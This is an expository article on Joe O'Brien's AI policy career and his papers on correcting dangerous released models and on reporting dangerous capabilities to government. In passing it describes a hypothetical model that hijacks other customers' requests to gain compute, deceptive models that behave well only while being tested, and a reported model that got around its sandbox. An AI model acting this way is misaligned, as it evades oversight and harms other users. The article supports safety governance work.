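# Joe O'Brien: career and research in AI policy

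## Education, Rethink Priorities and the start of IAPS

Joe O'Brien is an AI policy researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a nonpartisan think tank in the United States. He is on its Frontier Security team and mainly studies how much developers of advanced AI systems should have to disclose about them. Since 2023 he has written, nearly always with co-authors, about what a company should do when a model it has released proves dangerous, who should be told about dangerous capabilities, and whether a government could act on that information.

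The systems at issue are frontier AI models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time and may have capabilities that threaten public safety. Some of these capabilities are dual-use, meaning they can serve both defence and serious harm. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help engineers repair them or help intruders exploit them. O'Brien's 2023 paper on correcting models after release borrowed its approach from incident response, the cybersecurity practice of preparing for, detecting, containing and learning from harmful events.

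O'Brien took a BA in environmental studies at the University of Vermont. He then took an MA in Technology Ethics and Policy at Duke University and held fellowships at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and at Rethink Priorities, the organisation that created IAPS. His IAPS staff biography, *Joe O’Brien*, lists the degrees and fellowships without years.

GovAI is a research organisation with roots in Oxford. Its fellows spend three months on an AI governance project with a supervisor. GovAI noted in its *Winter Fellowship 2024 Wrap Up* (2024) that some of that year's fellows had worked on subjects entirely new to them. O'Brien was probably not in the 2024 group. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research nonprofit that has published some of his proposals, puts both fellowships before his time at IAPS, where he already had a post in January 2024. He was also working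 at Rethink Priorities by June 2023, so his GovAI fellowship was probably in early 2023 or an earlier winter.

### The AI team at Rethink Priorities

Peter Wildeford and Marcus A. Davis founded Rethink Priorities in 2018 because they thought too few organisations were comparing charitable causes rigorously enough to tell donors where money would do the most good. Davis and three colleagues (2025) called it a "think-and-do tank". Much of its research is unrelated to AI, including studies of the welfare of farmed fish and shrimp, credit for women in East Africa and public attitudes to plant-based meat. By the time Davis became sole chief executive, Rethink Priorities had grown from two people to more than 60. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. Many members of the movement regard catastrophe from AI as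 one of the most pressing problems.

Michael Aird and Amanda El-Dakhakhni led Rethink Priorities' AI Governance and Strategy team together in 2023, according to the page for a podcast interview with Aird, Hear This Idea's *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk* (2023). That June, Aird (2023) wrote in *RP's AI Governance and Strategy team* that the team had 11 staff and had recently narrowed its work to four subjects, with one to three people on each. These included compute governance, which concerns the chips and data centres that AI development needs. Two researchers worked on it, studying American export controls and ways of building safeguards into chips. One person covered China, and three worked on US regulation.

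According to Aird, the fourth group, lab governance, consisted of Zoe Williams (Research Manager), Shaun Ee (Researcher) and O'Brien (Research Assistant). O'Brien therefore had a staff title on the AI team by June 2023, though his later biographies mention only a fellowship at Rethink Priorities. Either the fellowship led to the job, or "fellowship" is a loose name for the job itself. Neither IAPS nor FAS explains which.

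The three had to find concrete measures AI companies could adopt to make a catastrophe less likely. They planned to offer each measure in tiers, so that a company could adopt the cheapest version at once and the costlier versions, which gave more assurance, when risks crossed some threshold. In June 2023 they were working on reports about safety culture, isolating digital systems, and "Post-Deployment Monitoring and Safe Shutdown practices". The last covers the same subject as the deployment corrections paper that O'Brien, Ee and Williams later wrote.

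Aird expected new recommendations every two to four weeks from mid-August. Rethink Priorities' tax return for 2023 lists only a handful of pieces of lab governance work for the whole year. That list is a selection, and much of the team's output was never public, but the team does not seem to have come close to a report every two weeks.

Aird also thought the whole team should shift its focus somewhat from companies to governments. Official and public concern about AI had grown faster than the team had expected, and domestic legislation looked more achievable than it had in 2022. He called the shift small or moderate and still wanted several people on lab governance. O'Brien's own work soon moved the same way, from the 2023 paper, which was addressed first to AI developers, to his 2024 work on disclosure, which included a proposal for Congress to fund a government office.

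### A new think tank inside an old charity

IAPS started publishing research in late September 2023, as Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* for the news site Semafor. Its parent organisation, Rethink Priorities, announced in *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* that it "has launched" the institute. Impala's profile *Rethink Priorities* reproduces text from the organisation's tax return, which specifies that the AI Governance and Strategy Department was "launched into a new think tank".

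This was the same team with a new public name. In *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, IAPS promised to "bridge the technical and policy worlds", a phrase Aird had used about the old team in June. The work on compute governance, China and regulation carried over. The announcement lists those three teams but then refers to "the above four areas"; the fourth is presumably lab governance, which the tax return includes. The people carried over too. El-Dakhakhni went on to direct IAPS's compute policy team, and Wildeford counts as a co-founder of both IAPS and Rethink Priorities.

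Rethink Priorities is the fiscal sponsor of IAPS, which did not begin as a separate legal entity. In a fiscal sponsorship, an established nonprofit provides the legal and financial home for another project. According to IAPS's *Governance*, Rethink Priorities' operations department handles the institute's operational needs, and the institute answers to Rethink Priorities' board. Rethink Priorities also provides benefits to IAPS's employees, and in its *Benefits and Perks* (2025) it described itself as the organisation that "legally supports" the institute. Kevin Neilon, who works at Rethink Priorities, disclosed the sponsorship when he wrote for Tech Policy Press about a subject involving IAPS (Tech Policy Press, *Kevin Neilon*).

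Still, IAPS was always somewhat different from the other projects that Rethink Priorities sponsored. Most fiscally sponsored projects start outside their sponsor. The AI safety group Truthful AI, for instance, moved to Rethink Priorities from another sponsor. IAPS grew out of one of the charity's own departments, and the accounts reflect this. The 2023 return gives IAPS its own entry, next to the one for animal welfare, with spending of about $1.5 million, and leaves it off the separate list of projects that Rethink Priorities sponsored or incubated that year. As late as 2025, Davis and his colleagues counted IAPS's publications as part of Rethink Priorities' own output, but not those of the other projects they supported. However, they kept IAPS's costs out of the core budget.

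Davis and his colleagues wrote in 2025 that IAPS "will spin off into a fully separate entity in 2026", and that the coming separation was one of the things putting extra demands on their operations staff. It is not clear whether the separation has happened. IAPS's governance page still describes the sponsorship in the present tense, so the institute may still be part of Rethink Priorities, or the page may be out of date.

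IAPS, O'Brien's employer, takes no money from for-profit organisations, which helps safeguard its independence when it recommends rules for AI companies. It relies on philanthropic foundations and individual donors, but a large share of its funding has come from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Matsakis traced the institute's first funding through Rethink Priorities to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had given Rethink Priorities $2.7 million in 2022 to study AI governance. In April 2025 it recommended a further $11.5 million over two years for IAPS itself, according to Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* (2025). That is $5.75 million a year, nearly four times what the work cost in 2023.

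Matsakis's complaint went beyond the source of the funds. She placed IAPS in a tradition that worries mainly that AI could displace humanity as the dominant power on Earth, and she argued that lawmakers should also listen to people outside it. This is a fair criticism of which problems a think tank chooses to study, but it is weaker against O'Brien's particular proposals. A plan for withdrawing a faulty model, or an office that takes reports of dangerous capabilities, could be useful even to someone who finds AI takeover far-fetched.

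IAPS (2025) reported that it had added ten staff that year, nearly as many as its whole team had in June 2023, and had chosen 29 policy fellows from more than 5,600 applicants. Its current description of itself, in *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI*, emphasizes national security more than the 2023 announcement did. The institute now divides its research into compute policy, international strategy and frontier security.

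### O'Brien's posts at IAPS

By January 2024, O'Brien was an Associate Researcher at IAPS. That month, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute published his summary of the paper he wrote with Ee and Williams. He was then studying how companies govern themselves and answer for their actions when they build and release frontier models. In the summary, *Deployment corrections* (2024), he presented the paper's framework as "one small part of a larger conversation" rather than a complete answer to AI risk.

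His next known title is Research Analyst on the Policy and Standards team. It appears in the older of two FAS biographies, which is undated but includes a photograph from June 2024. FAS described his interests there as evaluating new AI capabilities, reporting them and responding to them with policy. All three require a government's involvement, which fits the change of direction that Aird had recommended. In the later FAS biography, his title is Researcher, on the same team.

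That team name is out of date. IAPS places him on Frontier Security, and he signed his comments as "Researcher, Frontier Security" in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* in June 2026. He and Rosen gathered their colleagues' responses to the new order for that piece. Policy and Standards no longer appears among the institute's research areas, and Frontier Security seems to have taken over its work. Ee and Williams, who had both worked with O'Brien on lab governance, were also on the newer team.

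Outside IAPS, O'Brien was an AI Safety Entrepreneurship Fellow at FAS. He probably held the fellowship after the middle of 2024, since it is absent from his older FAS biography and the later one lists him as a former fellow. He is also a mentor in the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, which pairs people who want to enter AI safety research with more experienced supervisors. His project there is about ways to improve funding for research on AI safety and assurance, a subject he has also published on.

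### Shaun Ee, Zoe Williams and later colleagues

Ee, a co-author, brought the knowledge of cybersecurity. He had coordinated cyber policy for Singapore's government, in an agency under the Prime Minister's Office, and had been assistant director of the Cyber Statecraft Initiative at the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington. This experience probably helps explain why a paper about AI companies is modeled on how security teams handle a breach. Ee has a BA from Washington University in St. Louis and an MA from Peking University's Yenching Academy.

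Ee rose to manager at IAPS. He led the institute's dealings with policymakers and industry and, according to FAS's *Shaun Ee*, gave strategic direction to the Policy and Standards team, where O'Brien then worked. He later became a senior researcher on Frontier Security, and some of his research on AI and cybersecurity involved the UK government's AI Security Institute. He has since left IAPS, and Lawfare's *Shaun Ee* describes him as a consultant on AI policy and cybersecurity.

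Williams came from the technology industry, where she had led research and development in natural language processing across 13 teams on four continents and modernised the analytics work of New Zealand's largest online marketplace. She has a BSc in statistics and psychology from the University of Canterbury. After managing the lab governance group in 2023, she served as Acting Co-Director of IAPS, which is how FAS's *Zoe Williams* introduces her. She also led the Frontier Security team.

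IAPS made Zoe Williams Managing Director in 2025, when it also appointed Jenny Marron, a former State Department and National Security Council official, as Executive Director. Williams was put in charge of day-to-day operations, according to IAPS's *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron*. She also oversees all three research teams, according to IAPS's *Zoe Williams*, so the manager of O'Brien's first group now oversees the team he works in.

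His co-author on the 2026 response, Brianna Rosen, is Director of Research for Frontier Security. Jam Kraprayoon, Theo Bearman, Christopher Covino and Matthew Mittelsteadt, all researchers on the same team, contributed comments to the response.

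## Responding to dangerous models after release

On 30 September 2023, days after IAPS began publishing research, O'Brien, Ee and Williams released *Deployment Corrections*, a plan for companies that discover a model is dangerous after testing and releasing it. They propose deployment corrections, which are any restrictions a developer places on a model already in use, from blocking one user to shutting the model down. The paper focuses on catastrophes, defined roughly as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, but most of the tools it describes would also work against smaller harms.

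### Why testing before release is not enough

Testing before release will not catch every danger. Methods for assessing models were immature in 2023, and a general-purpose model has more possible uses than a company can test. Some failures appear only once a model is in use, for instance when it interacts badly with another system. A deceptive model might also detect that it is being tested and behave well until the test ends.

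A model can also gain abilities after passing its tests. Researchers get more out of released models by connecting them to external tools, arranging them as agents that plan and carry out tasks, or automating the search for better prompts. The developer's small updates may also add abilities, and the developer may not test each one. These changes can happen much faster than building a base model, which takes months, so an assessment made at release goes out of date.

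Later work supports this premise. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites the paper for the point that real use produces failures that testing cannot anticipate. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) cites it for the narrower point that models keep changing after release, though Bucknall had given feedback on the 2023 paper, so this citation is not fully independent. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and found that none published enough information for an outsider to check that the model it serves is the one it evaluated.

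### Five kinds of correction

The corrections depend on customers reaching the model through something the developer controls, usually an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. The list draws heavily on a 2023 paper by Toby Shevlane and colleagues about testing models for extreme risks.

- Limits on users: the developer blocks particular people or groups, or keeps a list of approved customers who retain access when everyone else loses it. It might disable the account of someone who is using the model to design a pathogen.
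- Limits on frequency of access: the developer caps the number of prompts per hour, or the number of users or applications. A cap would slow down someone mass-producing misinformation.
- Limits on capabilities or features: the developer might filter out answers that contain viral genome sequences, or stop customers from training the model further for their own purposes.
- Limits on use cases: the developer forbids high-stakes uses, such as self-driving cars, and penalises customers who break the rule. It has to know who its customers are for this to work.
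- Shutdown: the developer withdraws the model, cuts the power to the machines that run it, or destroys it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output.

A developer can combine these measures, for example by letting only outside auditors train the model further. The range of options matters because a company that could only shut a model down completely would hesitate to do it. O'Brien and his coauthors point out that Tay was easy to shut down because hardly anyone had come to depend on it in 16 hours.

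Removing a capability is hard. The authors concede that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, only steers a model away from dangerous answers. The ability remains, and a user who gets around the training may still be able to use it.

### The four stages

O'Brien, Ee and Williams adapted their process from a 2012 guide by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on handling computer security incidents. NIST's cycle has four stages: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and review. The adapted version keeps this order but moves recovery into the last stage, alongside the review. This suits AI because a model found capable of causing a catastrophe may have no safe version to restore, whereas engineers can usually clean a hacked server and put it back online.

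In the preparation stage, the company works out what could go wrong, what evidence would make it act and what it would do. The paper's example is a model that makes biological weapons easier to design. The company acts if there is clear evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or a harmless agent that requires similar skills. It calls an emergency meeting, restricts the model to safety-critical customers and moves everyone else back to the previous generation.

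O'Brien and his co-authors leave it to each company to decide who has the authority to make that decision, but they want it settled in writing beforehand. Some corrections have to be automatic, such as a filter that blocks instructions for making a pathogen, because waiting for a manager would take too long. People must also be able to act when no preset threshold has been crossed, since nobody will foresee every failure. The authors also raise the possibility of sharing the power to stop a model, as Toyota does with its Andon cord, which any worker on the production line can pull to halt it.

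During monitoring and analysis, the company repeats its tests for dangerous capabilities, checks the model's inputs and outputs, and collects reports from users, outside researchers and the press. Analysts separate real incidents from false alarms and authorised activity, such as a security team's practice attack. They pass serious cases to the chief information security officer.

Execution begins once the company has confirmed a serious incident. The company alerts the relevant government agencies and any developers whose models may share the problem, then tries to contain the harm and fix the cause. If a user is designing a pathogen, disabling their account may be enough to contain the harm. If they have already circulated the design, that incident can no longer be contained, but restricting everyone else's access may still prevent another. The fix might involve retraining and retesting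 the model, which takes time.

During recovery and follow-up, the company decides whether to bring the model back. O'Brien and his co-authors want an "extremely high bar" for this, ideally including tests by outsiders. They say safety-critical customers should hear first, with an explanation and their options for a replacement. For individual subscribers, a public announcement, an email and a later update may be enough. Some customers may get refunds or credits. Companies should also exempt emergencies from any contractual guarantee that the service will stay online, because such a guarantee would push them to bring back a dangerous model too soon.

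A response like this involves engineers, lawyers, product teams and executives, so the authors want one team to be clearly responsible for it. They suggest a security operations centre (SOC), which monitors an organisation's systems, typically around the clock. SOCs already analyse logs, gather intelligence about attackers and respond to incidents.

The paper's third scenario shows the advantage. Overnight, a model assigned to develop a universal antiviral hijacks other customers' requests to get itself more computing power. The chief executive and the security chief are asleep, so the head of the SOC team consults the playbook and shuts the model down without asking them. The authors accept that a trust and safety team, which deals with misuse and harmful content, could do much of this work instead. An SOC would need help judging whether an answer about virology is dangerous, and the authors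 put outside experts on the response team for reasons like this.

### What happens when a company raises its prompt limit

In the first of the paper's three scenarios, Company A has long sold access to its model safely. At users' request, the company raises its hourly prompt limit. Under the old limit, software that turned the model into an agent by prompting it repeatedly had to stop several minutes into each hour. Now the software works, and startups sell it to ordinary customers.

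Investigative journalists then discover that opposition forces have used these agents in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. It also emerges that a global network of agents has been using cyberattacks and targeted phishing to seek trade secrets about American computer chips. Nobody knows who has been prompting those agents.

The company's security operations center sees the news. Its manager alerts the chief information security officer and calls an emergency meeting, for which the company already has a playbook. The company restores the hourly limit for everyone except safety-critical customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services that use the model for narrow purposes. It tells customers by email and through the API portal, and it calls or messages safety-critical customers without this approval directly about switching to other systems. Over the next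 several months, the company identifies the attackers, adds further restrictions and tracking, and then lifts the limit.

The correction fits the cause, since agents need many prompts and a cap disables them without taking the model away from everyone. But the company learns of the campaign from journalists when it is already under way, and the cap cannot recover what the agents have taken. An attacker with many accounts might also get round the cap, depending on how the company counts prompts. The bigger lesson is that the company caused the problem by raising its own limit, and it could have tested agent software at the higher limit before offering that limit to customers. The paper does not draw this lesson from the scenario, although it warns elsewhere about untested updates.

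### Difficulties the authors concede

The first problem is that customers build products that depend on the model, and a sudden restriction can break those products. In some industries, a shutdown could lead to deaths. O'Brien and his co-authors recommend arranging fallbacks in advance, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff, and writing the developer's right to impose corrections into its contracts.

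Going back to an earlier version is practical for everyday faults. Engineers used it in 15.2% of the incidents in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025). According to *M-CARE* (2026), OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025, within days after users complained of hollow flattery and agreement with false statements. A good earlier version existed in these cases, but in the antiviral scenario the company refuses to go back to its older models because they might have the same tendency to seize computing power. Contracts do not solve the problem either because, as the authors note, a customer can agree to build a backup and then build a poor one. Their answer is probably good enough for most businesses, but for a power grid someone would have to check that the backup works.

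Staff who see too many false alarms stop treating alerts as emergencies, and an automatic system may withdraw a harmless model in response to one. The authors propose a graded response, with a low threshold for mild measures such as filtering and a high one for shutdown. This is sensible, but their own antiviral scenario shows the drawback of a high threshold. At first, about 15% of the model's responses have nothing to do with the request. Users see only about a tenth of those directly, so the ones they can mark unsatisfactory make up 1.5% of all responses. The automatic cut-off is 3%. Ignoring ordinary complaints, the model reaches it only when it has hijacked about 30% of requests. A lower cut-off would catch the problem earlier but might also be triggered by a temporary rise in ordinary complaints.

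Automated monitors miss many incidents even in ordinary operations. Sidhu and colleagues cite the same cloud services study's finding that people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Those were mostly routine technical failures, and a deceptive model or a patient attacker would presumably be harder to spot.

Commercial pressure is a more serious objection. A company that withdraws its model loses money while a less careful competitor keeps selling. A company that trusts its ability to correct a model later may also release it sooner. The paper's proposed solution relies mainly on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and on the voluntary commitments that leading developers made to the White House in 2023.

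Voluntary commitments have had a mixed record since then. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reports that eight of the twenty companies that promised safety frameworks at the 2024 Seoul summit had failed to keep the promise. It also reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems. That commitment concerned development, but a company deciding whether to withdraw a released model would face similar pressure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also found gaps in the existing frameworks. No company scored above 50% for its safeguards against misuse, and none proved that its safeguards met its own thresholds.

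In a footnote, the authors make better suggestions: penalties for companies that fail to pull a dangerous model promptly, and a mutual insurance club, like those in shipping, that would cover part of a company's loss when it has to withdraw one. Either would change the cost of withdrawing a model relative to keeping it available.

Finally, a developer cannot correct a model whose weights are public. Weights are the numerical values a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's permission. The authors admit that their restrictions are "largely unenforceable" for such models and exclude them from the framework. They advise developers to keep control of access and find other ways to get the benefits of openness, and they ask policymakers to explore requiring such control for high-risk models.

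An appendix, which draws on unpublished work by the researcher Lennart Heim, adds a partial remedy. Cloud companies could trace who is running a harmful open or stolen model and switch it off. This could stop a large service, since most large deployments run in cloud data centres. It would not stop someone running the model on their own machines, and designing a pathogen does not require a large deployment.

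Keeping the weights secret may not be enough. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that access controls fail once models are widely available, because even restricted models can leak or be rebuilt independently. In the 2023 paper's second scenario, users of one company's leaked model develop attacks that defeat the filters on another company's stronger model. The second company still controls its weights, but it has to withdraw its product from everyone, including approved customers, whose accounts the attackers might break into. For weights that are already public, the paper's only answer is help from cloud companies.

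### Later work on AI incident response

*Deployment Corrections* has directly influenced some later work, though less than a search for similar ideas would suggest. The closest follow-up, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), calls it "our report", repeats its five corrections and reprints its diagram of the four stages. The later paper treats corrections as one layer in a wider set of overlapping defences.

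Among independent researchers, Sidhu and colleagues engage most with the 2023 paper. They cite it in defining incident monitoring and for the observation that warning signs are scattered across partner companies, cloud providers and downstream developers. They also want monitoring to preserve the technical and organisational records that investigators will need. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, an early proposal posted on an effective altruism forum, makes preserving evidence the first priority, before anyone settles on an explanation. The 2023 paper recommends a root-cause analysis but has no step for securing the evidence. One of its shutdown options is to destroy the model and its data, but a company that did this too early could lose its best chance of learning what went wrong.

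In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall class an undisclosed change to a safety filter as a silent update, because it can leave the published evaluation out of date. Many deployment corrections are changes of this kind, although Abraham and Bucknall do not direct the point at the 2023 paper. O'Brien, Ee and Williams want companies to notify customers, but they also mention that security teams sometimes avoid alerting an attacker they are watching. They do not explain how a company should choose between notifying customers and keeping a change quiet.

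Zhang and colleagues set out four phases much like the paper's, but they do not cite it and take their phases from China's emergency response law, which also covers natural disasters and epidemics. Their response phase fills a gap in the paper by including suspension of the developer's own use of the model. Nearly all the 2023 corrections restrict outside customers, so a company could apply them faithfully and keep running a dangerous model for its own staff.

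Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, does not cite the paper either, and would give the government much more control. An agency would coordinate emergency containment where needed and could order all relevant developers to improve their safeguards. This would counter commercial pressure better than voluntary cooperation, because competitors would have to follow the same orders. It would not help with open models, which Ortega also leaves out of scope.

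*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) begins with the same NIST guide but does not list *Deployment Corrections* among earlier frameworks. It deals with AI systems that have escaped human control, when a developer's off switch may no longer be enough. Its measures range from isolating particular systems to shutting down networks and, in the worst case, power supplies, with catastrophic side effects. Much of *Deployment Corrections* would be useless by then, although its advice to agree on triggers and authority beforehand would matter even more.

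Tested response plans are still scarce. The 2023 paper offered an outline and three hypothetical scenarios. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) identifies a lack of incident response models suited to frontier AI and calls for playbooks that organisations have tested in exercises and for tools to return to a known safe version.

It also left open what a company must show before it brings a model back, a question that has since come up in practice. OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after the model got round its sandbox, the isolated environment that should have contained it, and restored access weeks later. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a literature search, done with the help of the AI model Claude, that found no solid framework for when to resume. Developers typically promise to reduce the risk to "an acceptable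 level" without defining acceptable. The closest proposal found sets a higher bar for resuming than for pausing, but does not specify which safeguards would be adequate for each dangerous capability.

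## Reporting dangerous capabilities to government and regulators

Under the 2023 plan for correcting released models, a company that confirms a serious incident alerts the relevant government agencies. That leaves open which agencies to alert and what they should do next. O'Brien has returned to these questions in several co-written papers. The audience he and his co-authors have in mind has narrowed over time from nearly everyone to a small group of officials.

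In *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023), Anderljung, Smith, O'Brien and seven colleagues argued that users, civil society and policymakers all need reliable information about the most capable language models. They argued that the public should not depend on developers for this information, because developers may hide bad news, as tobacco companies did for about fifty years, and even an honest company will not find every problem in its own model. They therefore wanted outsiders to test the models too.

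The authors' requirements for outside testing form the acronym ASPIRE: Access, Searching attitude, Proportionality to the risks, Independence, Resources and Expertise. A searching attitude means that testers also look for dangers nobody has listed, because companies can game standard tests, much as Volkswagen designed cars to meet emissions limits only when regulators were testing them. Independence means that the developer gives up some control over who does the testing, what they examine and whom they tell.

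Outsiders also need good tests to run. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025), which O'Brien co-wrote with fourteen others, notes that AI companies have much of the expertise but face a conflict of interest when they write tests for their own products. The paper favours a bigger role for public bodies where a risk is severe or a test depends on classified information.

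### Finders, a coordinator and defenders

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a private route for reporting dangerous AI capabilities, such as a tester's finding that a new model can help a novice build a biological weapon. Publishing such a finding would also alert people who want the weapon. Private reporting is meant to give the people who can defend against a capability as much time as possible before the public learns of it. The proposal followed interviews with 66 experts from government, industry and research.

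The proposal takes its definition of a dual-use capability from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. The order gives three examples: helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception.

Anyone who discovers such an ability is a "finder". Many finders would work for the developers, but others would be government testers, independent researchers or hired evaluators such as the testing organisation METR. O'Brien and his co-authors want Congress to make reporting compulsory for developers, with a deadline and penalties for missing or inaccurate reports. They do not specify the deadline, but they cite a US law that gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a cyber incident. Independent researchers could report voluntarily, to the developer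 or straight to the government. Employees and contractors would have legal protection if they reported something their company had kept quiet.

Reports go to an information clearinghouse called the coordinator. Its staff check what kind of danger a report describes, judge how urgent it is and pass it on. The authors expected between 100 and 1,000 reports a year, mostly from the five to ten companies with the most advanced models, and estimated that the coordinator would need 15 staff and $8 million a year. Known experts could sign their reports electronically, which would move them up the queue.

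The authors recommend judging urgency by copying a system that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses for software flaws. It sorts flaws by what officials should do, with labels such as "Track", "Attend" and "Act". The authors prefer this to a severity score out of ten, which does not always help anyone decide what to do. An AI version would still have to define its labels because, as they point out, one official might use "high" for a capability likely to cause ten deaths and another might reserve it for a thousand.

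The clearinghouse then sends the report to a working group of "defenders", the people who can reduce the danger. Each group has a lead agency. The tentative choices are the Department of Health and Human Services for biological weapons, the Department of Homeland Security for chemical weapons, the National Nuclear Security Administration for nuclear and radiological weapons, and CISA for cyberattacks. A report of a threat that could cause hundreds of deaths would go up to the President and the National Security Council.

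No existing agency is responsible for models that act on their own or copy themselves, so the paper assigns these capabilities to a team inside the clearinghouse. This is a reasonable stopgap, but it leaves perhaps the least understood danger with a 15-person office whose main job is sorting reports.

Defenders can test whether other models have the same dangerous capability, repair the systems it threatens, or tighten export controls. The developer can apply deployment corrections or pause its work on the model, and cloud companies can refuse to run the model.

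### Why a capability is harder to fix than a software flaw

The proposal is "loosely" based on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a long-standing practice in cybersecurity. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, sometimes through a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. The maker writes a patch, and the flaw then becomes public, ideally once users can protect themselves.

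A dangerous capability is often the harmful side of a useful skill rather than a mistake, and *Deployment Corrections* had already acknowledged that training may not remove it. Even a perfect fix would cover only one company's model, and a competitor might train another with the same ability a few months later. A lasting fix therefore usually requires measures outside the model.

Such reporting can work well in cybersecurity. In the first of the paper's two scenarios, a company discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. CISA confirms the finding, and federal agencies and the company use the model to find the flaws, then patch them. When a hostile state builds a similar model a year later, its attacks have little effect. This is close to the best case for the proposal, because attackers and defenders can both use the skill and the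 defenders get it first.

In the second, harder scenario, academic researchers test a new version of a developer's virus-design AI tool before its release and find that it could speed up the development of biological weapons. Companies that sell synthetic DNA generally screen orders by comparing them with known dangerous sequences, but this tool can produce designs that do the same harm without resembling any of those sequences.

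The researchers tell the developer, which must tell the clearinghouse. If the law did not require this and the developer did not report the finding, the researchers could use the whistleblower channel. The clearinghouse sends the report to the biological weapons group. Its lead agency confirms the finding in a Defense Department laboratory and brings in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and other agencies to work out which pathogens the tool could produce. Later, the agencies may ask the developer to restrict the tool to people with an institutional affiliation and a reasonable use for it. They also work with DNA companies on screening that does not rely on sequence similarity, and explore using the tool to design vaccines.

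In this scenario, forecasts suggest that many more groups could build a similar tool within six to twelve months, and some might publish it. New screening methods would have to be ready and in use at DNA companies in roughly that time. The paper does not estimate how long this would take. Its executive summary also describes the tool as open-source, which would mean the developer could not control downloaded copies.

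O'Brien and colleagues say that early warning helps only if malicious actors do not yet know about the capability or cannot get a model that has it. How much time a private report gives the government to respond depends on what competitors are building. O'Brien and colleagues set no date for telling the public. In software security, researchers usually publish a flaw after it is patched, but when nobody can patch a capability, there is no obvious time to end the secrecy.

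### The memo to Congress and the repealed order

The paper did not specify where the clearinghouse should be housed. In June 2024, FAS published a shorter version for Congress, a memo titled *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*. In it, Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024) proposed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. They asked Congress to fund the office there, to require reports from the developers of advanced models, and to assign agencies to lead the working groups. The reporting requirement would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that officials could raise or lower.

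BIS had the advantage of already receiving such reports under Executive Order 14110. The authors also considered CISA, the US AI Safety Institute (a government testing body) and an office in the Department of Energy. They noted that companies might have been more comfortable reporting to the institute because its parent agency is not a regulator.

The memo acknowledged that tests of 2024 models gave no cause for immediate concern. It proposed a small "fire alarm" that Congress could expand later. It recommended collecting reports of capabilities as well as incidents, because an incident report arrives only after something has gone wrong.

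The federal reporting system grew for a few months. BIS sent a mandatory survey to AI companies in January 2024. That September, it proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports on models that companies were developing or planned to develop in the next six months (Federal Register, 2024). Companies would have had to submit the results of tests for biological weapons, hacking and self-replication capabilities, and BIS would have kept the reports confidential.

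President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. This removed the instruction behind the proposed rule, but the statute the rule relied on, the Defense Production Act, remained. No final rule seems to have followed.

Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee had warned in their memo that the next administration might overturn the order, or that the courts might reject this use of the Act, which is mainly about preparing industry to support national defence. As fallbacks, they suggested voluntary reports, contracts that limit what agencies can do with a company's information, and a clearinghouse outside government. These are weaker than a legal duty because a company with an embarrassing result could choose not to sign up.

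Lawfare reported that an executive order in early June 2026 started a voluntary process for sharing models with officials before release. On 12 June the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 model, which had strong hacking abilities, and the more heavily safeguarded Fable 5. Access returned on 30 June. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026), a GovAI researcher and former Pentagon official, compared the episode to a "pickup game" in which both sides invented the rules as they went. Hersman wants a permanent centre where companies and intelligence agencies share information about threats, and cites a similar IAPS proposal for a "federal fusion point".

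Unlike the 2024 clearinghouse, Hersman's centre would send classified information to companies as well as receive their reports. This would be useful for assessing biological weapons risks, because a company may not know which of its model's abilities a real attacker would need.

### Models that only the company uses

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), which O'Brien co-wrote with four others, sets out what AI companies should tell regulators about a model that the public may never use. It is mainly for the companies' safety teams. The paper gives Anthropic's Mythos Preview as an example of a danger that outsiders could not see for six weeks. Anthropic used an early version internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April.

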